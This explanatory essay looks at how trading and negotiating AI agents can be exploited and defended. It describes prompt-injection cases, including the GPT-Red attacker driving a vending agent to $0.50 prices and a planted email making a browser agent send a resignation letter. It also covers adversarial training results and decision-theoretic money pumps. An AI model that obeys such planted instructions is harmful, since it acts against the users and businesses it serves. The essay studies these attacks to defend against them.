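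Such software also can't detect a poor choice that breaks no rule. In a second test, three agents bid for an item that was worth 90 to one of them and less to the others, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder can never do better than by bidding what the item is worth to it. The agent with the highest value did this in all 30 auctions when it ran on Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 when it ran on Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. It still won every time, and its bid didn't affect the price. But a rival bidding 80 would have beaten a bid of 75, and a rival bidding 95 would have made an agent that bid 100 overpay by 5. A company could introduce a weakness like this by replacing the model behind its agent, even if it left all its checks unchanged.

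The level of a fixed limit matters too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack on Vendy, an agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker, GPT-Red, is a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. It practised on a simulation of Vendy, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price the system allowed. It also got Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The price floor worked as designed, but a floor based on each item's cost would have prevented much more of the loss. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, which led to tests of new safeguards, but doesn't describe them.

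Developers can also require a person to approve certain actions. The agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, asks the user to confirm before it completes a purchase or sends an email, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Approval can stop even a new trick, if the user notices that something is wrong. But it takes the user's time, and few people would check every request closely if they got a hundred a day. It may also fail to stop a money pump, because a user who sees the swaps one at a time may approve them all.

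In March 2026 OpenAI recommended thinking of an agent as a customer service worker, who constantly deals with people who may be lying. Employers don't expect these workers to catch every lie, so they limit the damage, for example with software that caps the refunds a worker can give. Like the profit check that Liang and Xu recommend, a cap reduces what someone can gain by fooling the agent but doesn't make the agent harder to fool.

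### Training on known attacks

Training changes the model itself, so one repair can protect every product that uses it. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks and reports that this significantly improved the model's defences against instructions hidden in emails, documents and web pages. According to SecurityWeek, Google DeepMind continually identifies such attacks and trains the model not to respond to them. Google also uses separate models to detect malicious instructions, as well as safeguards in the surrounding software.

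This takes more work than a prompt rule, because the developer has to collect attacks, retrain the model and check that it still does its ordinary work. The protection may also be narrow. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's technical paper on its attacker, that collections of recorded attacks are too small, so a model quickly learns to resist the patterns in them but remains vulnerable to an attacker that adapts. SecurityWeek calls this kind of training a partial and probably temporary answer. Gavish (2026) similarly warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve this problem once and move on.

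### An attacker that keeps learning

OpenAI trained a model to attack the browser agent in Atlas by writing planted instructions. The attacker drafts an instruction, receives a simulation of how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning, and revises the draft. One of its attacks was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the resignation letter.

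OpenAI then trains the browser agent against the attacker, focusing on the attacks that still succeed. It also uses these attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. The same attack can therefore lead to both retraining and patches. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

OpenAI went further with GPT-Red, training it alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. Wallace and colleagues say the training took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows a model's initial training. They call it the largest documented training run devoted to language-model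 safety.

GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. One attack, found by an early version of GPT-Red, planted text that resembled the target's own reasoning, and the target treated the text as its own. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-Red sent its attacks directly, as a user would, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

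The 0.05% may overstate how safe the model is, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. KataGo also did well against attackers it had trained against, then lost to new ones. A harder test would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure how often its attacks succeeded.

In Anthropic's tests of browser agents running on Claude Opus 5, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8.

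In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared training against an attacker that learns with training on fixed attacks. They had one model play both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it disguised harmful requests and made harmless ones look suspicious. As the defender, it lost points for helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, so it couldn't win by refusing everything.

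In one test of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave a harmful answer 74% of the time before training. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 51%, and training against an attacker that was also learning reduced it to 37%. The second method's advantage probably came from the variety of the attacks. An attacker trained against an unchanging model used the same tactic 86% of the time, while one trained against a changing model used no tactic more than 30% of the time. The second method took 44% to 48% longer in its basic form, and its gains were smaller against some outside attack methods. One that plans an attack over several messages succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

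Liu and colleagues prove that if this training reached an equilibrium, the defender would answer every request safely. The proof relies on the defender always being able to refuse, which scores zero, so at equilibrium it never does worse than zero. Similarly, a bargaining agent that can walk away would never average less than its reservation value if it always chose the best response to its opponent, but it might still get very little of the gain. Real training also stops short of equilibrium, as KataGo's did.

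### A rule about whom to obey

OpenAI's training aims to teach a general rule, which it calls the instruction hierarchy. Instructions from OpenAI and the developer outrank the user's, and text from websites, emails and tools ranks lowest. OpenAI describes this as research towards models that can distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. An agent that has learned the hierarchy can ignore a planted instruction even when it has never seen the wording before.

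But the hierarchy doesn't tell an agent how to choose between offers, because offers aren't orders. An agent selling a forklift could ignore a fake notice from the marketplace and still refuse a flat $5,200, then accept $5,500 less a $300 collection charge, which comes to the same amount. The training also doesn't reward the agent for treating the two bids alike, so there is little reason to expect it to make the agent's choices more consistent.

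### Training a model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tried to train consistency directly in a small study from September 2026. The model states probabilities, a bettor looks for a guaranteed profit, and training adjusts the model to reduce that profit.

Checking whether a large set of probabilities is fully consistent can take an impractical amount of computation. Dragonevskiy therefore limits the bettor to small sets of statements. In the first training experiment, the bettor used pairs consisting of either a statement and its negation or the same statement in Russian and English. The guaranteed profit is half the difference between the two probabilities for a translated pair, and half the difference between their sum and one for a statement and its negation.

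In theory, removing these profits shouldn't make a model less accurate. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to both rain and no rain. Its squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whatever the weather. Moving both probabilities to 0.5 reduces the total to 0.50. Dragonevskiy extends an older proof that moving inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent ones always lowers this total.

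But a model can also become consistent in training without becoming accurate. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, four times on facts alone and four times on the same facts with a penalty for the bettor's profit. The penalty cut the median profit on negations about a hundredfold. However, two of the four penalised runs collapsed. Their probabilities agreed with one another but no longer matched the truth, and they did no better than chance on questions that required linking two comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either gives everything a probability of 0.5 or gives extreme answers that are consistent with one another.

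The second experiment added a calibration term, which penalised the model for the gap between its probability and the right answer on statements of known truth. For those statements, the total penalty was

$$\text{error on facts} + \lambda \times \text{guaranteed profit} + \mu\,(p-t)^2$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for a statement, and $t$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. In the main version, $\lambda$ was 0.3 and $\mu$ was 0.5. Dragonevskiy ran this ten times and kept the best saved version from each run. Eight of the ten runs met the standard set in advance for a healthy result, and a ninth barely missed it.

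These are the averages across runs, including the collapsed ones:

| | Before training | Facts only, first experiment | Facts and bettor | Facts only, second experiment | Facts, bettor and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across languages (mean) | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit on linked comparisons, not trained (mean) | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
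| New facts answered correctly | 55% | 86% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| Linked comparisons answered correctly | 72–73% | 95% | 70% | 94% | 91% |

Both the calibration term and the bettor seem to be necessary. When Dragonevskiy trained the model with the calibration term and no bettor, the profit on negations fell to 0.118, but the profit across languages didn't improve. The second experiment also changed how Dragonevskiy chose which version of the model to keep, so the calibration term may not be the only thing that prevented collapse.

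Training on pairs of statements also made the model more consistent on some sets of three, which the bettor hadn't used in training. Dragonevskiy had predicted that it wouldn't. The model improved on chains of comparisons. For example, if it gives a probability of 0.9 to one mountain being higher than a second, and 0.9 to the second being higher than a third, then to be consistent it must give at least 0.8 to the first being higher than the third, because each of the first two statements has only a 10% chance of being false. In the first experiment, training had no clear effect on another kind of three-statement set, in which the probability of "A and B" must fit the probabilities of A and of B.

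Training on one phrasing of a negation made the model more consistent on another phrasing too, though less than on the one used in training. Dragonevskiy tested this on Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family. On a Russian phrase for "it is false that", which the model had not seen in training, the bettor's profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for a model trained only on facts. On the phrase used in training, the profit was below 0.00001. The improvement therefore extended beyond the phrase used in training.

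Someone using this method on real conversations couldn't list every useful bet in advance, so Dragonevskiy replaced the exact calculation with a small network that learned where to bet. It was given four genuine pairs of related statements and four decoy pairs of unrelated ones, without labels to distinguish them. It started with about half its money on the genuine pairs and ended with 75%. The model it trained was about as consistent as one trained with the exact calculation.

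With a 7-billion-parameter model, the profit on negations again fell almost to zero, but one of four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the standard. Four later runs with adjusted settings all met it. A developer would probably have to find new settings for each model.

Even before this training, the larger model was one of the two that had looked consistent partly because they were almost certain of nearly everything. It was also almost certain of many statements about invented people and places, so a developer who tracked only the profit could mistake blanket confidence for improvement.

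This is a small study by one author. Dragonevskiy built the test statements from templates, trained only small models and read each probability from the first word of an answer. None of the models traded anything, and the training applied to their stated probabilities, not their preferences between goods or deals. The results show that training against a bettor can produce consistency that spreads a little beyond the bets used, but not that it would protect an agent in a market.

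### Proposals for training choices

Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* proposes similar penalties for choices as well as probabilities, but reports no training runs. For choices, a developer would give a model many made-up spending problems, measure how far its answers are from fitting any single set of preferences, and train it to reduce that distance. The developer would not have to decide what the model should prefer. If a model passes the tests Andrews chose, some consistent set of preferences fits all the answers collected.

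One of these tests checks whether a model's beliefs and preferences fit together. Suppose an agent can buy tickets that pay $3 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $3 if it stays dry. With $10 to spend and both tickets at $1, it buys six rain tickets and four dry ones. With $18 to spend and dry tickets at $2, it buys four rain tickets and seven dry ones. The first purchase suggests the agent thinks rain is at least as likely as dry weather, but the second suggests it thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. If the forecast hasn't changed and extra money is worth less to the agent the more it has, no single set of beliefs and preferences explains both purchases. The purchases would still pass the ordinary test for cycles in preferences, because the second set of tickets would have cost $11 at the first prices, more than the agent had.

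Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways, so that the penalty also covers choices that change with the wording. That would directly target the forklift seller's weakness. A second model could also search for new problems that expose inconsistencies. But Andrews warns that a model can be perfectly consistent and have terrible goals, so these penalties can only supplement other training. Developers would also have to decide which kinds of inconsistency to remove. For example, a strict penalty would discourage an agent from preferring known risks to unknown ones, which may be sensible caution.

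Andrews and Sarkar think models may already be able to answer consistently, because GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly consistent when they asked it all 14 questions at once. They suggest basing the reward for a whole group of answers on the guaranteed profit. A model trained this way might learn to consider related events before it answers a single question. Other researchers have trained models toward consistent probabilities without a bettor. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that models' predictions conflicted with one another over time. Further training reduced the conflict.

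### What developers do in practice

According to public accounts, developers combine several defences. They change prompts to make quick repairs, set fixed limits and require human approval for actions that could do serious harm, and train models against attacks that are likely to recur. Attackers that learn have made that training broader, and OpenAI used stronger ones for each new model in the first half of 2026. The published accounts mostly concern planted instructions and harmful requests. None seems to describe a laboratory finding that an agent lost money through inconsistent choices and then training it to choose consistently.

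Less is publicly known about agents that negotiate for companies. Firms put price limits, cost checks and human sign-offs around these agents, so code and people make the final decision. Outsiders can't tell from these safeguards what a vendor changes after an agent makes a bad deal, since the vendor may retrain the agent without announcing it.

Developers sometimes replace separate rules with something more general. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants instead of listing standalone principles. It keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. But the constitution concerns Claude's values, and an agent with good values can still put two different prices on the same deal.

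Models may also become more consistent for reasons unrelated to exploitation. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues, which found that later models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones. But when Dragonevskiy trained the small Qwen model only to answer factual questions correctly, it became much more accurate but less consistent, both on negations and on linked comparisons. A developer who retrains an agent to fix one mistake could therefore create inconsistencies elsewhere, and would not notice them without testing.

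## Would exploitation settle AI agents on one decision rule, and which?

A developer has a financial reason to train its agent to choose consistently if inconsistent choices cost more than the training would. Nobody has published figures for this comparison, but a few invented ones show how widely the result could vary.

### How strong the pressure would be

The yearly loss from a flaw is

$$\text{loss} = N \times h \times s \times d$$

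where $N$ is the number of deals the agent makes in a year, $h$ is the share of opponents who target the flaw, $s$ is how often they succeed, and $d$ is the average loss when they do. The developer should repair the flaw when the part of this loss that someone notices exceeds the cost of the repair.

The two markets below are invented, but their success rates come from Microsoft's test of absurd stories. The first market uses the results for GPT-5 sellers, and the second uses those for Qwen3-4B sellers.

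| | Mostly honest market | Hostile market |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Opponents who target the flaw | 1% | 50% |
| Attempts that succeed | 0.5% | 17.1% |
| Loss per success | $20 | $20 |
| Yearly loss | $1,000 | $1,710,000 |

In the mostly honest market, a $50,000 repair wouldn't pay for itself within a year even if the developer knew about every lost dollar. In the hostile market, it would, even if the developer noticed only 3% of the losses. This low threshold could matter because users with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't notice that they were worse off.

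The four numbers also affect one another. If the opponent keeps whatever the agent loses, it earns an average of 10 cents per attempt in the mostly honest market and $3.42 in the hostile one. If each attempt costs 50 cents in computing and wasted time, only the weaker agent is worth attacking. Weak agents therefore attract more opponents, and an improving agent may stop facing pressure well before its flaw is gone.

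The people who lose money when an agent is exploited often can't fix the agent. A flaw that costs a thousand small firms $200 each per year isn't worth much attention from any one of them. The developer could fix it for all of them at once, saving them $200,000 a year in total, but has little reason to unless they complain or switch to another agent.

Inconsistency can also waste money when nobody is exploiting it. Grace gives the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, each undoing some of the others' work. An agent and its owner can also waste money between them if their preferences conflict, even if the agent itself is consistent. In another of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays.

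Such waste can happen in any deal, so it may push agents towards consistency more than exploitation does. An agent that wastes five cents on each of a million deals a year loses $50,000, which is 50 times what opponents take in the mostly honest market.

### Which inconsistencies would go first

Developers will probably remove inconsistencies that are frequent, costly and easy to measure. If a high headline price sways a selling agent, its owner can discover this by replaying old negotiations with the offers reworded, then estimate how much the flaw costs and check whether a repair worked. The same is true of an agent that quotes two customers different prices for the same order, though the customers may notice the difference before the owner does.

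Inconsistencies are more likely to survive if they are rare, involve things without a market price, or cause losses that nobody sees. An agent that books one family holiday a year may choose inconsistently between cabins and flats for as long as it is in use. Nobody trades the isotopes and accident victims that language models ranked in circles, so no trader will make the models lose money over those rankings.

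Some consistency may spread from one area to another, as it did among money-pumped volunteers and in Dragonevskiy's small models. But removing a cycle means giving up one of the preferences in it. The job candidate who likes both rank and salary has to accept a trade-off that they used to reject. If an agent's owner cares about each of the comparisons, giving one up is a loss to the owner, and it may be larger than the loss it prevents.

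### Repairs, checks or a general rule

If exploitation changes agents at all, they could end up with many local repairs, checks around an unchanged model, or one general decision rule.

Local repairs are the cheapest option when new tricks appear slowly. Suppose each repair costs $5,000, and training an agent to choose consistently costs $500,000. If opponents find ten new tricks a year, ten years of repairs cost as much as the training. If they find a thousand a year, the training pays for itself in about five weeks, provided it stops the new tricks.

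Opponents that search automatically make the faster rate more plausible. The opponent that Wang and colleagues built needed only its profits as feedback, so a seller with ordinary sales records could run a similar search. But a developer can run the same search, so easier attacks make patches quicker to produce as well as more necessary. KataGo's history suggests that quicker patching isn't enough when opponents can keep searching after each patch.

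Outer checks suit a company that rents its model and can't retrain it. They work best when the company can describe a bad deal in numbers, such as a price below cost. They also weaken the case for more ambitious fixes, such as retraining. If a cap on refunds cuts the average loss in the hostile market from $20 to $2, the yearly loss falls to $171,000, and training that costs $500,000 no longer pays for itself within a year. But the larger losses could return if the company gave the agent a job without the cap.

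A general rule is more attractive when one model serves many customers and strangers can test it freely. But training an agent to resist tricks may also make it harder to persuade with good reasons. For example, a good selling agent will listen when a buyer asks for a lower price because a forklift has a cracked mast.

Suppose the training makes an agent so suspicious that it loses 1% of its honest deals, each worth $5. This would cost $49,500 a year to prevent $1,000 of losses in the mostly honest market, and $25,000 to prevent up to $1.71 million in the hostile market. In principle, a consistent agent need not lose honest deals, because it can ignore the wording and still respond to relevant facts, but the developer has to teach it to tell wording from relevant facts.

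For most commercial agents, the most likely result is a mixture of outer checks and local repairs. Agents that make huge numbers of similar deals with strangers seem more likely to settle on one rule for comparing prices, though that rule might not extend to their other decisions.

### Two rules for agents that others can predict

Consistent preferences and probabilities do not fully determine how an agent should calculate expected utility. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should treat its own choice as evidence when it sets the probabilities in that calculation. The answer matters when an opponent can predict the agent, as someone with a copy of its program often can by running it in advance.

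Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* gives a small version of Newcomb's problem, the standard puzzle about predicted choices. You may take one of two boxes, L or M. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already filled them. If it expected you to take L, it put $100 in L and $110 in M. If it expected you to take M, it left L empty and put $10 in M.

Evidential decision theory recommends the choice you would be happiest to learn you had made. If you learned you had taken L, you would be 90% sure that it contained $100, so L is worth $90. If you learned you had taken M, you would expect 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $110 = $20. An evidential reasoner therefore takes L.

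Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. Your choice cannot change what is in the boxes, and M contains $10 more than L whatever the predictor expected. A causal reasoner therefore takes M, and usually ends up with less money.

In a case like this, the two theories give these values to a choice $a$:

$$\text{evidential: } \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(a,s) \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

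Here $s$ is a way the predictor may have filled the boxes, and $U(a,s)$ is what the agent gets from choosing $a$ in that case. $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of $s$ given that the agent chooses $a$, while $P(s)$ is the probability of $s$ without treating the choice as evidence. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calls these the two most influential theories and says that decades of debate have produced no consensus.

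### The two-box offer

A causal reasoner can defend taking M by pointing out that the predictor had already decided how much money to offer. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that leads a causal reasoner to hand over money when it could have walked away, which is harder to defend.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both know her predictions are right 75% of the time.

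Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities, in the buyer's view, that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and $p_0$ the probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that the buyer would choose it, so the chance of money in it is $p_0 + p_2$. For box 2, the chance is $p_0 + p_1$. Together these come to

$$2p_0 + p_1 + p_2 = 1 + p_0 \ge 1$$

so at least one box has a chance of ½ or more. A causal reasoner therefore expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, and buys it. But whichever box it buys, the seller has predicted the purchase with a probability of 75%, so the box contains money only 25% of the time. The buyer gets back $0.75 on average for its dollar and loses $0.25.

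An evidential reasoner calculates an expected loss of $0.25 from buying either box, so it declines. The causal reasoner agrees with this estimate once it has paid, because it then knows which box it chose.

The buyer loses because of the rule it follows, so following that rule more consistently wouldn't help. It hasn't believed a lie, and it knows how accurate the seller is. The seller hasn't reworded anything or used a cycle in the buyer's preferences.

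The seller can turn this into a certain profit. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A causal reasoner predicts on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so, so it pays the $0.20. This is a dominated choice, because it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An evidential reasoner would also pay on Monday if it knew that a causal reasoner would take over on Tuesday.

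The seller doesn't have to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are often this predictable. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

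Instead of hiding banknotes in boxes, a real supplier could attach a secret rebate to whichever of two products it expected a purchasing agent not to order. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same input, a supplier with an exact copy of the agent could predict its order perfectly. The randomness in a language model's choices protects it fully only if it picks each product equally often. If an agent picks one product in 60% of test runs, the supplier can be right 60% of the time by always predicting that product.

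*Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a losing bet that doesn't require a predictor. Billy has a slip of paper with a sentence on it, and Suzie must choose between two bets on whether the sentence is true. The first bet wins $10 if it is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if true and loses $10 if false. The sentence is that past events have already determined that Suzie will take the second bet.

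Causal decision theory recommends the first bet, because she can't change the past and that bet pays $9 more whatever the past was like. But taking it makes the sentence false, so she is certain to lose $1. She would have been certain to win $1 with the other bet.

### Randomising and declining to play

A buyer could protect itself in the two-box offer by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. It would find $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But under ordinary causal decision theory, tossing a coin is never strictly better than picking the better box. The two options are tied only when the boxes seem equally good, and the seller may be able to break the tie by adding a cent to one box. She could also remove the money if she saw the buyer toss a coin. Tossing one would then lose money, so a causal reasoner would go back to choosing predictably.

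A cautious causal reasoner might decline to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer that, instead of exact probabilities for the boxes, has several possible sets of probabilities, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is. It judges each box by the set that is worst for that box. This buyer declines the offer but still takes M in Newcomb's problem.

Solomon (2025), *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, reaches a similar result with a risk-averse buyer. In a related puzzle, you can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, between which a predictor has divided $100. If the predictor expected you to take a box, it put all $100 in the other one. If it expected you to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. An ordinary causal reasoner always expects at least $50 from one of the boxes, so it never takes the envelope.

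Solomon's risk-averse reasoner squares the chance of getting each extra amount, which makes good results count for less. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected it to choose the envelope, and a 25% chance for each box. Each box then has a 75% chance of containing at least $50 and a 25% chance of containing $100. The reasoner values each box at (0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25, so it prefers the envelope.

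In the two-box offer, caution protects the same reasoner only under some beliefs. It would decline if it thought each box had an even chance of containing $3, because 0.5² × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. But if it became confident that the seller had predicted a refusal, it would expect money in both boxes and buy one.

A causal reasoner could also choose a whole plan on Monday and follow it on Tuesday. This prevents the certain loss, because buying nothing is better than paying $0.20. But if the seller has already made her prediction and just offers the boxes, the planner still buys one and loses $0.25 on average.

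Gallow defends causal reasoners even though opponents can exploit them. In one example, a predictor that is right 80% of the time fills three boxes, A, B and C. If it expected A, it put $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If it expected B, it put the money in C and the bill in A. If it expected C, it put the money in A and the bill in B. A causal reasoner takes B when offered only A and B, C when offered only B and C, and A when offered only C and A.

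These choices form the same cycle as those in a money pump, and the reasoner will pay to change a choice it has already made. Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons within one agent. Each choice is rational when the agent makes it, but an agent that can't commit itself to a plan may lose money over the whole series. This may excuse the agent, but its developer would still want to stop the losses.

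### How an evidential reasoner loses

Opponents can exploit evidential reasoners too. Suppose an evidential reasoner faces Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem on behalf of a boy called Oliver, who can see into the boxes. If Oliver describes the contents, the reasoner will take box M, which it now values at $20. If he doesn't, it will take box L, which it values at $90. It would therefore give up $60 of Oliver's money to keep him quiet, since that would leave $30, which is still more than $20. Yet M contains $10 more than L whatever Oliver sees.

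In the *evidential blackmail* example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an AI agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour. The researcher will demand a payment of less than $150 million only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both.

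An evidential reasoner that receives this demand pays because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, even though it can't prevent one. If there is no scandal, which is 99.6% likely, the researcher sends the demand only to an agent that would pay. A causal reasoner refuses, so it receives the demand only when there is a scandal.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs bets that guarantee a loss for agents who follow evidential decision theory. In the main version, a person forgets each waking before the next. Another version involves no memory loss and has two identical agents, White and Black, who share a bank account and can't communicate. There is a ¼ chance that only White will wake, a ¼ chance that only Black will, and a ½ chance that both will.

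Before this happens, a bookmaker offers them a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if only one agent wakes. It then offers each agent that wakes a second bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if both are awake. If they accept every bet, these are the results:

| | Only White wakes | Both wake | Only Black wakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening bet | +22 | −20 | +22 |
| White's later bet | −24 | +9 | none |
| Black's later bet | none | +9 | −24 |
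| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The opening bet pays 21 on average and costs 20, so both kinds of reasoner accept it. When White wakes, it knows there is a ⅔ chance that Black is awake too. A causal White expects the later bet to pay ⅔ × 33 = 22. This is less than 24, so it declines.

If White follows evidential decision theory, it assumes that Black, being identical, will make the same choice. Accepting earns them 18 in total if both are awake and loses 24 otherwise, so White expects a gain of ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4. White accepts, Black reasons the same way, and they lose 2 whatever happens.

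White counts the 9 that Black would gain if both are awake, but not the 24 that Black would lose by being awake alone, because White is awake and so knows that Black isn't awake alone. Before anyone woke, the agents could have worked out that always accepting the later bet would lose 3 on average.

An evidential reasoner could avoid the loss by treating its choice as evidence only about agents in exactly the same situation. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you also expect her to be kind to people on her right. The bookmaker doesn't need to know more than the agents, since the scheme still works with two bookmakers who each know only what one of the agents knows. Conitzer's argument applies when a choice is evidence about similar choices, but apparently not when it is evidence about a predictor.

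Causal reasoners aren't safe from bets of this kind. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a Dutch book against causal reasoners who use one of the two standard ways of assigning probabilities after waking. An older Dutch book works against those who use the other.

### Which rule competition would favour

An opponent that can choose the game can often find one that its target's rule handles badly. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some case. In Weatherson's example, a player sees a coin toss and announces "up" or "down", and an opponent that can predict the player's strategy then guesses the coin. These are the player's winnings:

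| | Opponent guesses heads | Opponent guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says "down" | 0 | 44 |

An evidential reasoner says "up" on heads and "down" on tails. This tells the opponent how the coin landed, and the reasoner averages 42. A player who follows a version of causal decision theory that Gallow defends always says "up". The opponent learns nothing and has to guess, so the player averages 127. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, both would play as before, but the evidential reasoner would do better. Other causal theories recommend different choices in this game, so an agent that had settled on causal reasoning would still need to choose a version.

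How well a decision rule does can also depend on how many other agents use it. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a two-player game in which two causal reasoners lose $5 each and two evidential reasoners gain $5 each on average. In a mixed pair, the causal reasoner gains $15 on average, while the evidential reasoner should expect to lose $15.

A causal reasoner ends up with $10 more than an evidential reasoner would against the same partner, whichever kind the partner is. Competition therefore favours causal reasoning if agents meet at random, although everyone would be richer if they were all evidential. Evidential reasoners do better only if more than three quarters of each kind's games are against its own kind. Copies of one model might meet each other that often inside a single company, but probably not in an open market.

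An agent can avoid most of the losses described here if it chooses a complete plan before anyone predicts its behaviour, and takes into account that the prediction will depend on the plan. Such an agent takes L in Newcomb's problem, buys neither of the seller's boxes and refuses to pay the blackmailer. In Conitzer's example, it accepts only the opening bet and gains 1 on average, and in Weatherson's game it always says "up".

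This resembles a developer's position, since a developer trains a model before opponents study it. A developer that kept whichever version earned most against opponents that predict its choices would tend to keep versions that behaved as if they had planned this way. But following a plan can earn less when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the agent planned to take L and then learns that the predictor expected M. L is empty and M contains $10, so the agent earns nothing by following its plan. Weatherson thinks cases like this count against such rules.

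Training might also push agents in a different direction. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn how much reward each action earns and favour the best. Such an agent can settle only on a choice that still looks best once it knows it will make that choice. In Newcomb's problem, only M passes this test, so the agent couldn't learn to take L. In the two-box offer, no fixed choice passes, because an agent that knew it would decline would expect $3 in both boxes. The result may not apply to language models, because developers often train them by adjusting their behaviour more directly.

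### A shared rule is easier to study

If many agents came to use the same rule, opponents would have more reason to study it. Suppose a trick costs $10,000 to find and earns 20 cents per attempt, so an opponent needs 50,000 attempts to recover the cost. An agent with its own habits that makes 5,000 deals a year isn't worth studying, but a thousand such agents sharing one rule make five million deals a year between them. Sharing a rule could therefore increase the share of opponents that are hostile, even while it removes many of the flaws they used to exploit.

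A shared rule also makes agents easier to predict. An opponent that knows every copy is a causal reasoner can design something like the two-box offer without first searching for a weakness. It can also use one copy to forecast what another will choose. Copies may also make the same mistake together, as White and Black do.

The developer benefits too, because it can study one rule in more depth than a thousand sets of habits. Agents that share a rule can still be somewhat unpredictable if they keep their reservation values private and choose at random between equally good offers.
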